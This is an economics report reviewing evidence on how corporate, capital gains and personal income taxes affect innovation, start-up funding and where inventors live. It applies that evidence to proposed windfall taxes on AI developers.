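The best evidence on whether tax guarantees protect investors would be what investors give up to get them. In 2010, after a major earthquake, Chile offered to extend mining companies' existing tax guarantees if they paid higher taxes for a few years. Most accepted, which suggests that they valued the extension, though some may have feared a worse tax if they refused. A government could offer AI developers a similar choice, for example between a 25 percent rate that might change and a 28 percent rate guaranteed for 15 years. If few took the guarantee, fear of future taxes would be a weak reason to give developers tax breaks.

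Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki combined the results of many studies in *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* (2021) and found that investment treaties had almost no effect on foreign direct investment. But most of that investment had nothing to do with windfall taxes, so treaties might still matter to the few companies that expect very large profits.

India's tax holiday both removes a tax and promises that it won't return for 21 years, so a boom in Indian data centers after 2026 wouldn't show which of the two attracted investors. Researchers could compare India with countries that offer a similar exemption for only five or ten years. Companies replace their servers about every five years but use the buildings and power connections for decades. If the longer promise matters, India should attract more investment in buildings and power connections than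 those countries do, not just more servers.

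## How corporate and top income taxes have affected innovation

The best evidence on whether taxes reduce innovation comes from ordinary taxes on company profits and high incomes. These are not rent taxes, so the results need adjusting to apply to AI windfalls.

### American states from 1940 to 2000

*Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) compared American states as their taxes changed between 1940 and 2000. It matched tax rates to 2.78 million patents by 1.74 million inventors and allowed three years for a tax change to affect patents.

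The keep rate is the share of an extra dollar that a person or company keeps after tax. When the corporate keep rate fell by 1 percent, a state produced 1.3 to 2.8 percent fewer patents. When the keep rate for people at the 90th percentile of income fell by 1 percent, the state produced 0.8 to 1.8 percent fewer patents. Later patents cited the average patent about as often as before, so higher taxes seem to have reduced the number of good ideas as well as trivial ones.

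A state that cuts taxes may also be trying to attract business in other ways. Akcigit and colleagues therefore made a second set of estimates from changes in federal taxes, which no single state controls. Taxpayers could deduct state taxes from their federal income, so a federal change had different effects in different states. For example, cutting a federal rate from 50 to 40 percent lowers the combined rate by 10 points in a state with no tax, but by 9 points in a state with a 10 percent tax. The estimated effects were somewhat larger with this method, at 2.3 percent for personal taxes and 3.5 percent for corporate taxes.

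Akcigit and colleagues also compared states that made unusually large tax changes with a weighted mix of similar states that didn't. The large changes averaged 2.25 points for personal taxes and 4.1 points for corporate taxes. Three to four years after a large increase, a state had roughly 12 to 15 percent fewer patents. They say this matches their main results, but here they divide by the percentage change in the tax rate, not in the keep rate. Using the keep rate, the corporate effect is 1.6 to 2.0 percent, which does match, but the personal effect is 3.5 to 4.4 percent, about twice their largest main estimate.

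### Less invention, or the same invention elsewhere

A state can lose patents because its inventors produce fewer of them or because inventors choose to live elsewhere. Akcigit and colleagues followed individual inventors to separate these two effects, and give a formula for adding them up. By this formula, personal taxes have a total effect of 1.77 percent, of which about 1.51 comes from inventors producing fewer patents. Corporate taxes have a total effect of 1.08 percent, of which about 0.32 comes from lower output and the other 0.76, or 70 percent, comes from inventors' choice of state.

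Akcigit and colleagues conclude that almost all of the corporate tax effect comes from innovation moving between states, a little stronger a conclusion than this breakdown supports. But they also found that federal corporate taxes had much smaller effects on the country's total patents than state taxes had on each state's. A national tax on AI profits should therefore reduce total innovation by less than one would predict from the state figures, not counting any work that moves abroad.

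When the corporate keep rate fell by 1 percent, inventors who worked for companies produced about 0.5 percent fewer patents, while independent inventors showed no clear response. When the personal keep rate fell by 1 percent, independent inventors produced 4.1 percent fewer patents and company inventors 1.1 percent fewer. AI developers' researchers are company inventors, so the average response to personal taxes probably overstates theirs. Both taxes had weaker effects on individual inventors after 1970.

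The study leaves out anyone who never patented, so it can't show how many people didn't become inventors because of taxes. Its corporate tax rates are also imprecise for companies that operated in several states, which probably makes the measured effect too small.

### Companies on either side of a state border

Mukherjee, Singh and Zaldokas (2017), in *Do corporate taxes hinder innovation?*, studied companies instead of states. One test compares neighboring counties across a state border, which have similar economies but different taxes. HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where two of them worked, summarizes the results for tax changes between 1990 and 2006. Within two years of a tax increase, 67 percent of affected companies filed about one fewer patent, an overall fall of about 5 percent. Companies also spent less on research and introduced fewer new products.

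The finding on research spending is in doubt, because Ljungqvist and colleagues found no such fall when they studied state tax increases over an overlapping period. A border comparison can also exaggerate the loss. If companies on each side of a border file 100 patents a year, and a tax increase moves five of those patents across, the taxed side will have 95 and the other side 105. That is a gap of about 10 percent, although the total hasn't changed.

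Mukherjee and colleagues found that tax increases lowered innovation, but tax cuts didn't raise it in the same way. In a policy brief, Mukherjee and Zaldokas (2017) warn that a government couldn't quickly reverse the losses by cutting the tax again. If so, even a temporary windfall tax could do lasting damage to innovation.

Atanassov and Liu disagree in *Can Corporate Income Tax Cuts Stimulate Innovation?* They found that large corporate tax cuts raised innovation about as clearly as tax increases lowered it. Most of the change came two or more years after the tax change, so a study of only the first two years could easily miss the benefit of a cut.

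Atanassov and Liu argue that taxes reduce "pledgeable income", the part of its future income that a company can credibly promise to the people who finance it. Suppose a project costs $100 and brings in $130, but the company can promise only 80 percent of what it has left after tax, because its managers need a share to keep working hard. Without a tax, it can promise $104, which is enough to raise the $100. A 25 percent tax on the $30 profit leaves $122.50, of which it can promise only $98, so nobody will finance the project even though it is still profitable. The evidence fits this explanation, since tax cuts had more effect on companies that were short of finance or had few physical assets to offer as security.

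A Brown tax wouldn't cause this problem. At a rate of 25 percent, the state would pay $25 of the $100 cost, and the company could promise $78, which is more than the remaining $75.

American "addback" laws also raised taxes on income from intellectual property. Companies in high-tax states had been paying royalties to their own subsidiaries in low-tax states, which let them deduct the royalties in one state and pay little tax on them in the other. The addback laws stopped the deduction. A research brief from the Cato Institute reports that these laws raised state revenue and reduced innovation, with no sign that companies moved their patents to foreign subsidiaries.

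This evidence may not apply to taxes on AI developers' royalties, because the starting point was unusual. A company that did its research in a high-tax state could deduct the cost there and receive the income where taxes were low, so the state was effectively subsidizing the research. Ending that subsidy could reduce innovation even if the remaining tax was neutral.

### German towns and research spending

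German towns set their own tax on business profits. In *Profit Taxation, R&D Spending, and Innovation*, Lichter, Löffler and colleagues (2025) studied more than 10,000 changes to these local taxes, along with national reforms that affected some towns more than others. They measured research spending with a survey that covers nearly all German companies that do research, and compared companies whose tax changed with others in the same region and industry.

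*Der Einfluss lokaler Steuerpolitik auf betriebliche F&E-Aktivitäten* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2024) reports that companies spent about 8 percent less on research eight years after a local tax increase of one percentage point. Tax cuts of the same size raised research spending by about as much. The tax changes that towns made averaged only 0.8 percentage points, and more than 90 percent of them were increases.

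A separate test used Germany's 2008 tax reform, which cut the total tax rate by about nine percentage points in most towns but by eight in towns with high local taxes. Research spending in the high-tax towns eventually fell about 9 percent behind, according to the online appendix to Lichter and colleagues' paper. This is strong evidence of cause and effect because a national law created the difference, rather than towns' own responses to local conditions.

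Some of the research may have moved elsewhere. For each percentage point increase in the tax, companies that belonged to a larger group cut their research spending by about 12 percent on average, compared with 5 percent for independent companies, perhaps because groups could shift projects to another site. But independent companies still cut back. The estimates also hardly changed when Lichter and colleagues compared companies within the same commuting area. If companies had moved research short distances to avoid the tax, that comparison would have shown a larger gap in spending between companies whose taxes rose and those whose taxes didn't.

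The effect on inventions is less certain. Lichter and colleagues found a fall in patents weighted by how often later patents cited them, but the fall in the plain count wasn't statistically significant. Only a quarter of the companies ever applied for a patent, so patent data leave out much of what the companies developed. They probably also leave out much of what AI developers produce, because those developers can keep their methods secret.

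Research was a small part of most of these companies' business, so an 8 percent change in it was a small amount of money. Lichter and colleagues estimate that each euro of tax cut raised research spending by 26 cents. Suppose an AI developer earns a profit of $4 billion and spends $40 billion on research. One more percentage point of tax would cost it $40 million. If it cut research by 26 cents for each dollar of tax, it would spend about $10 million less, or 0.03 percent. If it cut research by 8 percent, it would spend $3.2 billion less. The German results can't show which estimate is closer for such a company, so it would be a mistake to apply the 8 percent figure to AI developers.

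The money figure also suggests that general tax cuts are an expensive way to encourage research. In a 2021 version of their paper, Lichter and colleagues cite estimates that British tax relief for research raised research spending by £1 to £1.70 for each pound it cost. The USC Schaeffer Center nevertheless suggests that US lawmakers consider lower corporate tax rates to attract biomedical innovation. A general cut could still make sense as a way to attract companies from abroad, but much of the money would go to companies that do no research.

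### Why top inventors may respond less

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, argue that lower top tax rates would attract few important inventors. Using tax records for 1.2 million American inventors, they found that a small number earn a very large share of the rewards. In Marginal Revolution's summary of the argument, people who expect to be top earners would become inventors even at a high tax rate, so a tax cut mostly draws in people with less to contribute. A tax cut also does nothing for talented people who have never come across innovation as a career.

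Lower taxes may have little effect even if nobody knows who will succeed. Suppose a would-be inventor has a 1 percent chance of earning $10 million, and otherwise takes home $100,000. Cutting the top rate from 50 to 40 percent would let a successful inventor keep about $6 million instead of $5 million, which raises the would-be inventor's average take-home income by about $10,000. But most people value an extra dollar less when they are rich. Someone who cares about percentage changes in income would value the tax cut about as much as an extra $180 if they don't succeed.

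This reasoning applies to people choosing a career, but a large venture capital fund that backs hundreds of companies would value the $10,000 in full, because it can count on some of them succeeding. Rare and very large rewards therefore make founders less sensitive to taxes on success, but make their investors more sensitive to taxes that don't refund losses.

Bell and colleagues based their conclusion on a model of career choice, not on observed responses to tax changes. It doesn't directly conflict with the findings of Akcigit and colleagues, who studied people who were already inventors. Akcigit and colleagues did find that high personal taxes made inventors less likely to produce a patent with at least ten citations. But about 42 percent of inventors had ten citations in any three-year period, so this is weak evidence about the few whose work matters most.

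### The estimates compared

The table shows the main estimates as the effect of raising the tax rate by one percentage point. The figures for the American states start from the average combined tax rates in the data, which are 46 percent for companies and 34 percent for high earners.

| Study | Tax | Outcome | Effect of one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and colleagues | Personal, US states | Patents in the state | −1.2% to −2.7% |
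| Akcigit and colleagues | Personal, without moves between states | Patents | About −2.3% |
| Akcigit and colleagues | Corporate, US states | Patents in the state | −2.4% to −5.1% |
| Akcigit and colleagues | Corporate, without moves between states | Patents | About −0.6% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Corporate, US states | Patents per affected company | About −5% for a typical increase, not for one point |
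| Lichter and colleagues | Profits, German towns | Research spending | About −6% on average, −8% after eight years |

The corporate estimates range from 0.6 to 8 percent, partly because they measure different things. The lowest excludes inventors' moves between states, while the highest is for spending at particular sites and may include research that moved between sites. But all the estimates have the same sign, so it is hard to argue that ordinary profit taxes have no effect on innovation.

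### Research deductions and the 2017 tax law

Ordinary profit taxes often fall on the normal return, which a rent tax exempts, so they should be more harmful. The difference is smaller for research than for most investments because companies can often deduct research costs immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* estimates that immediate deduction lowers the corporate-level marginal effective tax rate on US research to zero. With shareholders' taxes and the research credit included, the rate is −30.3 percent, which is a subsidy.

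So a profitable company that does research in the United States already faces something close to a Brown tax on that research, plus a subsidy. If such taxes still reduce innovation, the tax on the normal return can't be the main reason. More likely explanations are a shortage of cash, unrefunded losses, effort that can't be deducted and the option of moving elsewhere. A Brown tax would solve the first two problems but not the others.

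The timing of deductions can matter as well as the tax rate. The 2017 US tax law cut the federal corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent, but it also required companies to spread their deductions for domestic research over five years, starting in 2022. Congress restored the immediate deduction in 2025.

Suppose a start-up had $100 million of revenue and spent all of it on research. In the first year it could deduct only $10 million of that spending, so it owed $18.9 million in tax despite having no profit. If it later earned enough to use the remaining deductions, the delay would cost it only about $2.4 million in today's money at 5 percent interest, but it still had to find the full $18.9 million at once.

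The law as a whole is a poor test of how tax rates affect innovation, because it changed the rate, the deductions for equipment and the taxation of foreign profits together. The 2022 change is more useful, because researchers could compare companies that did equally large amounts of research but had different amounts of cash. If only the companies short of cash cut back on research, that would suggest a tax with immediate refunds would do much less harm.

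### What the evidence implies for a rent tax

A shortage of cash also affected the German results. Companies with the most long-term debt relative to their sales cut research by about 10 percent for each percentage point increase in the tax rate, compared with 5 percent for other companies. The average effect therefore overstates the harm from a Brown tax, which gives companies money when they invest. It probably also overstates the effect of an ordinary profits tax on a developer like Anthropic, which can raise tens of billions of dollars, though not on a start-up that struggles to raise money.

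However, scaling up these studies' results in proportion to the size of a windfall tax is likely to understate the harm, unless the government also shares companies' costs through the tax. Most of the changes studied were only a few points, whereas a windfall tax might take half of a company's profits above a threshold. Each additional point takes a larger share of what a company keeps when the rate is already high. A company that pays 21 percent keeps 79 cents of each extra dollar, and one more point of tax reduces that by 1.3 percent. At a rate of 80 percent, one more point reduces what it keeps by 5 percent.

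Extrapolating from these studies to large tax increases is unreliable. If the corporate rate rose from 21 to 60 percent, the share of profits that companies keep after tax would fall by about half, from 79 to 40 percent. Akcigit and colleagues' estimate that excludes moves between states would imply about 20 percent fewer patents. Their largest state estimate, a 3.5 percent change in patents for each 1 percent change in the share kept, would imply about 91 percent fewer.

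The studies could also understate the harm from a windfall tax because they mostly follow existing inventors and companies. A windfall tax without refunds would do the most harm to start-ups, and the data don't include start-ups that were never founded. So the evidence is a reason to expect a Brown tax to do less harm than the table shows, but not a reason to expect the same of a windfall tax.

### How to measure a rent tax's effect

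The right study would vary the rate of a tax that already refunds losses and lets companies deduct all costs immediately. For example, a government could invite companies to apply for such a tax, then use a lottery to assign half of them a rate of 25 percent and the other half 50 percent. It would have to guarantee both rates for long enough that fear of a later change didn't affect the results.

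If the tax were neutral, the two groups would spend the same amount on research on average. If the 50 percent group spent less, the tax would be failing to account for some costs, such as founders' unpaid effort. Researchers would need to track each company's worldwide spending to detect work that moved abroad. They would need to wait at least four years, because the German effects took that long to reach full size. A second lottery, among people who hadn't yet started a company, could measure the effect on new ventures.

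If research spending typically changes by around 50 percent for reasons unrelated to tax, such a study would need about 1,600 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5 percent difference, or about 100 in each group to detect a 20 percent difference. There are far fewer frontier AI firms than that, so the study would have to rely mostly on smaller software and AI companies, whose decisions may depend less on the hope of an enormous profit.

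An easier but weaker test would be to check whether research spending fell less when countries with an allowance for corporate equity raised their corporate tax rates than when other countries did. If it fell just as much, the allowance's exemption for the normal return would be doing little to protect innovation.

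## Whether capital gains taxes reduce the money available to start-ups

A start-up may go years without making a profit. Its founders and first investors usually make their money by selling shares for more than they paid, so the main tax on their success is the capital gains tax on that increase in value. In the United States, the top federal rate is 23.8 percent, and most states tax the gain too. People can deduct losses from other capital gains, but a founder with no other gains can deduct only $3,000 of losses a year from other income.

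People owe capital gains tax only when they sell, and the longer they wait, the lower the effective rate. Poterba (1989), in *Venture Capital and Capital Gains Taxation*, considers shares that grow by 10 percent a year with no inflation. A 28 percent tax on the gain at sale is equivalent to taxing each year's growth at 23.3 percent if the owner sells after five years, and at 13.9 percent after 20. Owners who keep their shares until they die never pay the tax.

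### Investors' money and founders' willingness

A capital gains tax could reduce the supply of money by making start-ups a worse investment. It could also reduce the demand for money by making people less willing to leave a salaried job to found or join a start-up.

Suppose an investor puts $1 million into a start-up that has a one-in-ten chance of turning it into $15 million and otherwise loses it all. A pension fund, which pays no tax on its gains, gets back $1.5 million on average. An individual who pays 23.8 percent and gets no relief for losses gets back about $1.17 million on average. If both will invest only when they expect at least $1.3 million back, only the individual declines. The start-up goes without the money only if no untaxed investor replaces the individual.

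American venture capital funds raised far more money after Congress cut capital gains taxes in 1978 and 1981. New commitments averaged $380 million a year in 1976–1978 and $3.93 billion in 1982–1984, in 1987 dollars. Poterba doubted that the tax cuts had drawn in most of this money. In 1978, the Labor Department also relaxed a rule that discouraged pension funds from making risky investments. Pension funds' share of new commitments to independent venture funds then rose from 15 percent in 1978 to 39 percent in 1987, while individuals' share fell from 32 to 12 percent.

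The other 88 percent in 1987 came from investors who didn't pay personal income tax, such as pension funds, foundations, companies and foreigners. Poterba calculated that if individuals had kept their investment in these funds at its 1977 level, the industry would have been only 12 percent smaller in 1987. He thought the tax was more likely to matter through its effect on founders and employees, who often accept shares in place of wages.

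This argument is weaker for the first money a company raises. In a 1976 survey of new technology companies, insiders and other individuals had supplied about 25 percent of the capital by buying shares, and venture capitalists had supplied 10 percent. The tax might also be why individuals supply only a small share of venture funds, as the economist Henry Aaron suggested to Poterba.

Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner found further support for the demand explanation in *What Drives Venture Capital Fundraising?* (1998). Investors, even tax-exempt ones, committed more money to venture funds when capital gains tax rates were lower. A tax cut couldn't have directly raised tax-exempt investors' returns, but it could have led more people to start companies worth funding.

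Founders, like would-be inventors, may still care less about a tax on success than their average payoff suggests. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that founding a venture-backed company brings an average payoff equivalent to $460,000 a year after tax. But most founders get nothing, so a moderately risk-averse person would give up only about $60,000 a year in wages for the chance to found one.

### The effort of fund managers

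Poterba's division leaves out venture fund managers, who choose and advise the start-ups and typically keep about 20 percent of the fund's profit. They pay capital gains tax on that share even if all the fund's outside investors are exempt.

*Startups, Venture Capitalists and the Capital Gains Tax* (Keuschnigg and Nielsen 2002) models a company that needs effort from both its founder and its financier. Neither can hold the other to a promise to work hard, because nobody can verify effort. Suppose a financier owns 40 percent of a start-up, and spending time on it would raise its expected value by $100,000. The financier will do this only if the time is worth less than $40,000, since the founder gets the rest of the gain. A 25 percent tax with no deduction for the time lowers that limit to $30,000, so a financier whose time is worth $35,000 would no longer do the work, even though it would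 add $100,000 to the company's expected value.

In this model, even a small tax does significant harm because founders and financiers already put in too little effort without it, whereas in most markets a small tax stops only activities whose benefits barely exceed their costs. Refunding losses wouldn't solve the problem, because reducing the loss from failure slightly weakens founders' and financiers' incentive to work to avoid it.

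Dimitrova and Eswar (2022), in *Capital Gains Tax, Venture Capital and Innovation in Start-ups*, looked for this effect in 5,102 American start-ups with patents. Between 1992 and 2014, states raised their capital gains taxes 98 times and cut them 210 times. In 62 percent of the observations, the start-up and its lead venture firm were in different states, so Dimitrova and Eswar could separate the effect of taxing fund managers from the effect of taxing founders.

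When a venture firm's state raised its capital gains tax, the start-ups the firm backed produced fewer patents. The estimated fall for each percentage point of tax was 1.3 percent using one method and 2 to 3.4 percent using another. Venture firms also invested less, backed fewer companies and wrote off more of them. Tax increases in the start-ups' own states had less consistent effects.

The evidence that these tax increases reduced patents is stronger than the evidence for why they did. An earlier draft, *Capital Gains Tax and Innovation* (Dimitrova and Eswar, 2018), attributed the fall to founders taking fewer risks. The later version attributes it mainly to venture firms providing less support. But the growth in patents slowed within a year, which seems very quick if the cause was worse advice. The average tax increase was only 0.69 percentage points, so the results are a poor guide to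 the effects of a very large increase.

### The exclusion for small business stock

A federal tax break provides a test of a larger change in the tax rate. Since 1993, buyers of newly issued shares in certain small companies have been able to exclude part of their gain from tax. By 2003, this exclusion for "qualified small business stock" saved them little, because the effective rate was 14 or 15 percent and the ordinary rate on capital gains was 15 percent. In 2010, Congress exempted the whole gain, up to a cap, on shares bought after September 27, 2010. The company could have no more than $50 million in assets, and the owner had to keep the shares for at least five years. Companies in fields such as health, finance and consulting didn't qualify.

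In *Capital gains taxation and funding for start-ups*, Edwards and Todtenhaupt (2020) found that the full exemption raised investment per funding round by about 12 percent. They compared rounds in eligible industries with rounds in excluded ones, before and after the change. In an earlier draft (2018), they estimated the increase at 10.3 percent and found it only in companies with more than one founder, perhaps because these companies were more likely to understand the rules.

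The draft estimated that the change produced $8.43 billion of additional funding, and cited an official forecast that it would cost $5.1 billion over about ten years. That forecast now looks much too low. *Quantifying the 100% Exclusion of Capital Gains on Small Business Stock* (Abdulrauf, Auten and colleagues, 2025) found that taxpayers excluded more than $40 billion of gains in 2021 alone. Tax on those gains at the top federal rate would have been about $9.5 billion, although some owners would not have sold their shares without the exclusion.

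The exclusion probably did more than raise the price of shares in companies that investors would have funded anyway, although higher prices could also explain larger rounds. Abdulrauf and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Chen and Farre-Mensa that found more new companies, more jobs at start-ups and easier access to first-round venture money in the eligible industries.

The more generous exclusion also seems to have changed which companies got money. Campello and Junqueira (2025), in *Tax Incentives and Venture Capital Risk-Taking*, studied 158,000 pairings of investors and companies. After the change, venture firms were 40 percent more likely to provide an eligible company's first funding and 74 percent more likely to back one that had nothing to sell yet. Companies whose shares they held for at least five years failed more often but were also twice as likely to reach a value of $1 billion.

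Angel investors, who invest their own money, could use the same exclusion but didn't take more risk. Campello and Junqueira attribute the difference to fund managers sharing in the gains but bearing little of the losses, so they benefit more from taking risks. *Capital Gains Tax, Venture Capital and Innovation in Start-ups* also emphasizes the role of fund managers, so Poterba's data on who supplies the money may understate how much the tax matters.

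But some of the money for eligible companies probably would otherwise have gone to other companies. Companies just above the $50 million limit received 33 to 64 percent less follow-on funding than those just below it. Funds with similar investments in excluded industries also drew less money from their investors. If money moved from excluded industries to eligible ones, Edwards and Todtenhaupt's comparison would overstate the increase in total investment.

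### The 2025 expansion and calls for repeal

In 2025, Congress raised the asset limit to $75 million and let investors exclude half of their gain after three years, rising to all of it after five. According to the Tax Foundation, the cap on the gain also rose from $10 million to $15 million, or ten times what the owner paid for the shares if that is more. Warren and King (2026), in *Letter from Senators Warren King to JCT on QSBS Exclusion*, cite an official estimate that the changes will cost $17.2 billion through 2034. They criticize Congress for expanding the exclusion instead of reforming or repealing it. The Tax Foundation criticizes the exclusion for distorting the economy, and Ramzanali lists repeal among the ways to tax AI.

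Most of the benefit of the exclusion goes to rich people. Abdulrauf and colleagues found that taxpayers with average incomes above $1 million received nearly 75 percent of the excluded gains from 2012 to 2022. Warren and King put the share at 94 percent. Abdulrauf and colleagues didn't count the excluded gains as income, which may explain part of the difference. But any tax break for successful investments will go mostly to people whose investments succeeded, so these figures don't show whether those people would have invested without it.

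The cap makes the exclusion less important to someone hoping for an enormous success. A founder who makes $15 million pays no federal tax on it. A founder who paid almost nothing for shares and sells them for $1 billion can still exclude only $15 million, which saves about $3.6 million in federal tax, or less than 0.4 percent of the gain. Families can exclude more by giving shares to relatives, each of whom can exclude another $15 million, but covering a $1 billion gain would take dozens of relatives.

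Other proposals would tax gains before people sell. Wamhoff and colleagues describe a bill from Senator Wyden that would tax gains on publicly traded shares every year and add a charge at sale for assets that are harder to value. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that taxing all gains each year would reduce founders' average ownership at the time of sale by 25 percent, because they would have to give up shares to pay the tax. If the government refunded the tax when a company's value fell, the proportion of founders who end up with something would rise from 16 to 47 percent. Without refunds, even cautious founders would be worse off.

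### From AI start-ups to frontier developers

The exclusion can suit a new AI company well. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) says holders of such stock are typically founders, early investors and early employees, whose shares are often a significant part of their pay. The asset limit counts cash and the cost of other property for tax purposes, not the company's valuation. A start-up could therefore raise $60 million, spend it on rented compute and salaries, and raise another $60 million without passing the limit. But if it raised $100 million at once, it would exceed the limit as soon as the money arrived, and the new shares wouldn't qualify.

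A frontier developer is far too large to issue such shares, and many of its investors don't pay personal capital gains tax:

| Investor | Federal tax on a gain from selling AI shares | Can it use the exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Founder, employee or angel | Up to 23.8% | Yes, on qualifying shares |
| Venture fund manager | Up to 23.8% on a share of the fund's profit | Yes, on qualifying shares |
| Pension fund or foundation | Usually none | It rarely needs to |
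| US technology company | 21% corporate rate, before other deductions | No |
| Foreign company or sovereign fund | Usually none, though its own country may tax it | It rarely needs to |

Technology companies can delay the tax by keeping their shares and reduce it with other deductions. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, but these are rates on all their profits, and either company could pay a different rate on gains from AI shares. There seems to be no public data on how much of each frontier developer's stock belongs to taxed and untaxed investors.

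A higher capital gains tax would therefore probably have little effect on how much money frontier developers can raise, though it would reduce what their founders and employees keep. But a windfall tax on the developers' profits would lower the value of everyone's shares, including those held by exempt investors such as pension funds and sovereign funds, so these investors couldn't simply replace taxed ones.

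The effects on start-ups and frontier developers also can't be separated completely, since some start-ups might become leading developers. California, where both OpenAI and Anthropic began, ended its version of the exclusion in 2013. Campello and Junqueira found that the failure rate of Californian venture firms' eligible investments then fell by two-thirds, which suggests that the firms took fewer risks. The state still produced leading AI companies, but nobody knows which others might have appeared if it had kept the tax break.

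### How to test whether the start-up evidence applies to AI

The 2025 expansion offers a better comparison than the one between industries. Companies with $50 million to $75 million in assets can now issue qualifying shares, while slightly larger companies in the same industry can't. Researchers could compare how much AI companies in the two groups raised before and after the change. They should also check whether the total for both groups rose, in case investors only moved money from the larger companies to the smaller ones.

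According to Abdulrauf and colleagues, the tax office learns about qualifying shares only when someone sells them and claims the exclusion. If companies had to report these shares when they issued them, researchers could also follow the companies that failed. Warren and King have asked Congress's tax staff which industries issue the shares and how many of the people claiming the exclusion invested through venture funds.

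For frontier developers, the most useful evidence would be who buys their shares before and after a large change in capital gains tax. If taxed investors buy less after an increase but the developers still raise as much as similar companies abroad, tax-exempt investors have replaced them. If the developers raise less than those companies, the tax reduces funding even for frontier developers, and researchers could then check whether exempt investors also bought less.

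## Whether researchers and founders move in response to taxes

A tax that barely affects how much money a frontier developer can raise may still matter if it leads the people who build the models to live elsewhere. Economists measure this response with a mobility elasticity, the percentage change in the number of people living in a place when the share of income they keep there rises by 1 percent.

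Suppose a country has 10,000 AI researchers who grew up there and 1,000 from abroad, and it cuts its top tax rate from 50 to 45 percent. Researchers now keep 55 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, a rise of 10 percent. If the elasticity is 1 for foreigners and 0.03 for locals, the country gains 100 foreign researchers and keeps 30 more of its own. The total grows by 1.2 percent, so the combined elasticity is about 0.12.

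### Star inventors at home and abroad

Those two elasticities come from Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*. They followed inventors across eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000 and defined "superstars" as the top 1 percent by citations to their patents. To isolate the effect of taxes, they compared superstars with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year, who were less likely to earn enough to pay the top tax rate.

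In a 2015 working paper, Akcigit and colleagues estimate that cutting the top tax rate from 60 to 50 percent would let an average country keep 1 percent more of its own superstar inventors and attract 26 percent more foreign ones. With a ten-point cut, the United States would keep 0.1 percent more of its own and attract 18.3 percent more from abroad. In Britain, where inventors can more easily leave for a similar job elsewhere, the increases would be 8.1 and 27.1 percent.

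Elasticities are smaller for locals than for foreigners partly because most inventors stay in their home country whatever the tax rate. Even a noticeable change in the number who leave is therefore a small percentage of those at home. The form of the statistical model also produces this pattern. A simpler comparison of countries over time still found a large difference, with elasticities of 0.08 for top inventors at home and 0.47 for those abroad.

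The US tax reform of 1986 cut the top rate from 50 to 28 percent. The number of foreign superstar inventors in the United States grew by 6.8 percent a year before the reform and 16.4 percent a year afterward, while growth in the number of less successful foreign inventors hardly changed. This is good evidence that the reform attracted superstars, but it implies an elasticity of about 3, three times the main estimate, so the response to one reform doesn't reliably predict the response to another.

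### Star scientists in American states

People can move between American states without getting a visa or learning a new language. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, tracked scientists in the top 5 percent by number of patents from 1977 to 2010. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1 percent relative to another, the net flow of these scientists to the first state eventually rose by 1.8 percent.

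That figure is for people who move, not everyone who lives in the state. The number living there rises by about 0.4 percent a year until relative taxes change again, which would add up to about 4 percent after ten years. For example, New York cut its top rate from 7.5 to 6.85 percent in 2006. Moretti and Wilson estimate that this brought in about three more star scientists a year, which would make the number living there 2.6 percent higher after a decade.

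Scientists who worked for companies moved in response to personal taxes, but academic scientists did not, perhaps because they care more about colleagues and prestige. Company scientists also moved in response to state corporate taxes, partly because companies with laboratories in several states placed more of their star scientists where those taxes were low.

Corporate taxes had no effect on scientists' moves in states that tax a company only according to its sales there. In such a state, a company's tax bill is the same wherever its scientists work. A tax on AI profits based on where customers are would therefore give developers little reason to move their researchers.

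### Why some groups respond more than others

Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2020), in *Taxation and Migration*, collected the main estimates of how personal income taxes affect where people live:

| Group | Moves studied | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Top footballers, foreign | Between European countries | 1 |
| Top footballers, at home | Between European countries | 0.15 |
| High-earning foreigners | Into Denmark | 1.6 |
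| High-earning Danes | Back to Denmark | 0.02 |
| Richest 1 percent | Between Spanish regions | 0.85 |
| Millionaires | Between US states | 0.1 |

The Danish figures come from a tax break that began in 1992. Foreigners who earned above a threshold could pay a flat 30 percent for up to three years, while the ordinary top rate was 68 percent. The number of foreigners above the threshold more than doubled compared with the number just below it. In sports and entertainment it rose more than fivefold, but in other industries it less than doubled. Footballers can do the same job in almost any country, but many other professionals have skills or contacts that are worth less elsewhere.

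People can leave a small place without moving far. Someone who leaves a Swiss canton can keep the same job and friends, but leaving the United States usually means giving up both. Kleven and colleagues therefore expect migration to respond more to taxes in small places than in large ones, and they warn against applying one country's estimate to another.

Their formula for the tax rate that raises the most revenue, if people respond only by moving, is 1 / (1 + elasticity). In the earlier example, that is 50 percent for the foreign researchers alone but about 89 percent for a tax on everyone. This difference explains why several European countries offer lower rates only to newcomers. The formula leaves out any effect of the tax on how hard people work and any benefit that researchers bring to the people around them, so the best rate for AI researchers would be lower.

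### Why a tax on profits is different

A tax on a company's profits affects its researchers only through their pay and the value of their shares. If a researcher earns a salary of $400,000 and receives shares worth $600,000 a year, a windfall tax that lowers the share price by 20 percent reduces the researcher's total pay by 12 percent, to $880,000.

Moving from San Francisco to London for the same employer wouldn't restore any of that money, because the shares would be worth no more there. The researcher would have to join a company that doesn't owe the tax. A researcher can avoid a personal income tax, by contrast, by moving to another country without changing employers. The elasticities above measure that kind of move, so they can't show how many researchers would leave a developer whose profits a government taxed. The developer could also offer researchers more shares to keep them, which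 would shift some of the cost to other shareholders.

### California's billionaire tax

In October 2025, a health workers' union proposed a California tax that would have fallen directly on founders' shares. Proposition 40 would have taken 5 percent of the net worth of billionaires who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, according to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*. The tax would have excluded real estate and pensions, and 90 percent of the revenue would have gone to health care. According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, the state would have valued each fortune on December 31, 2026, and taxed all of it, not just the part above $1 billion.

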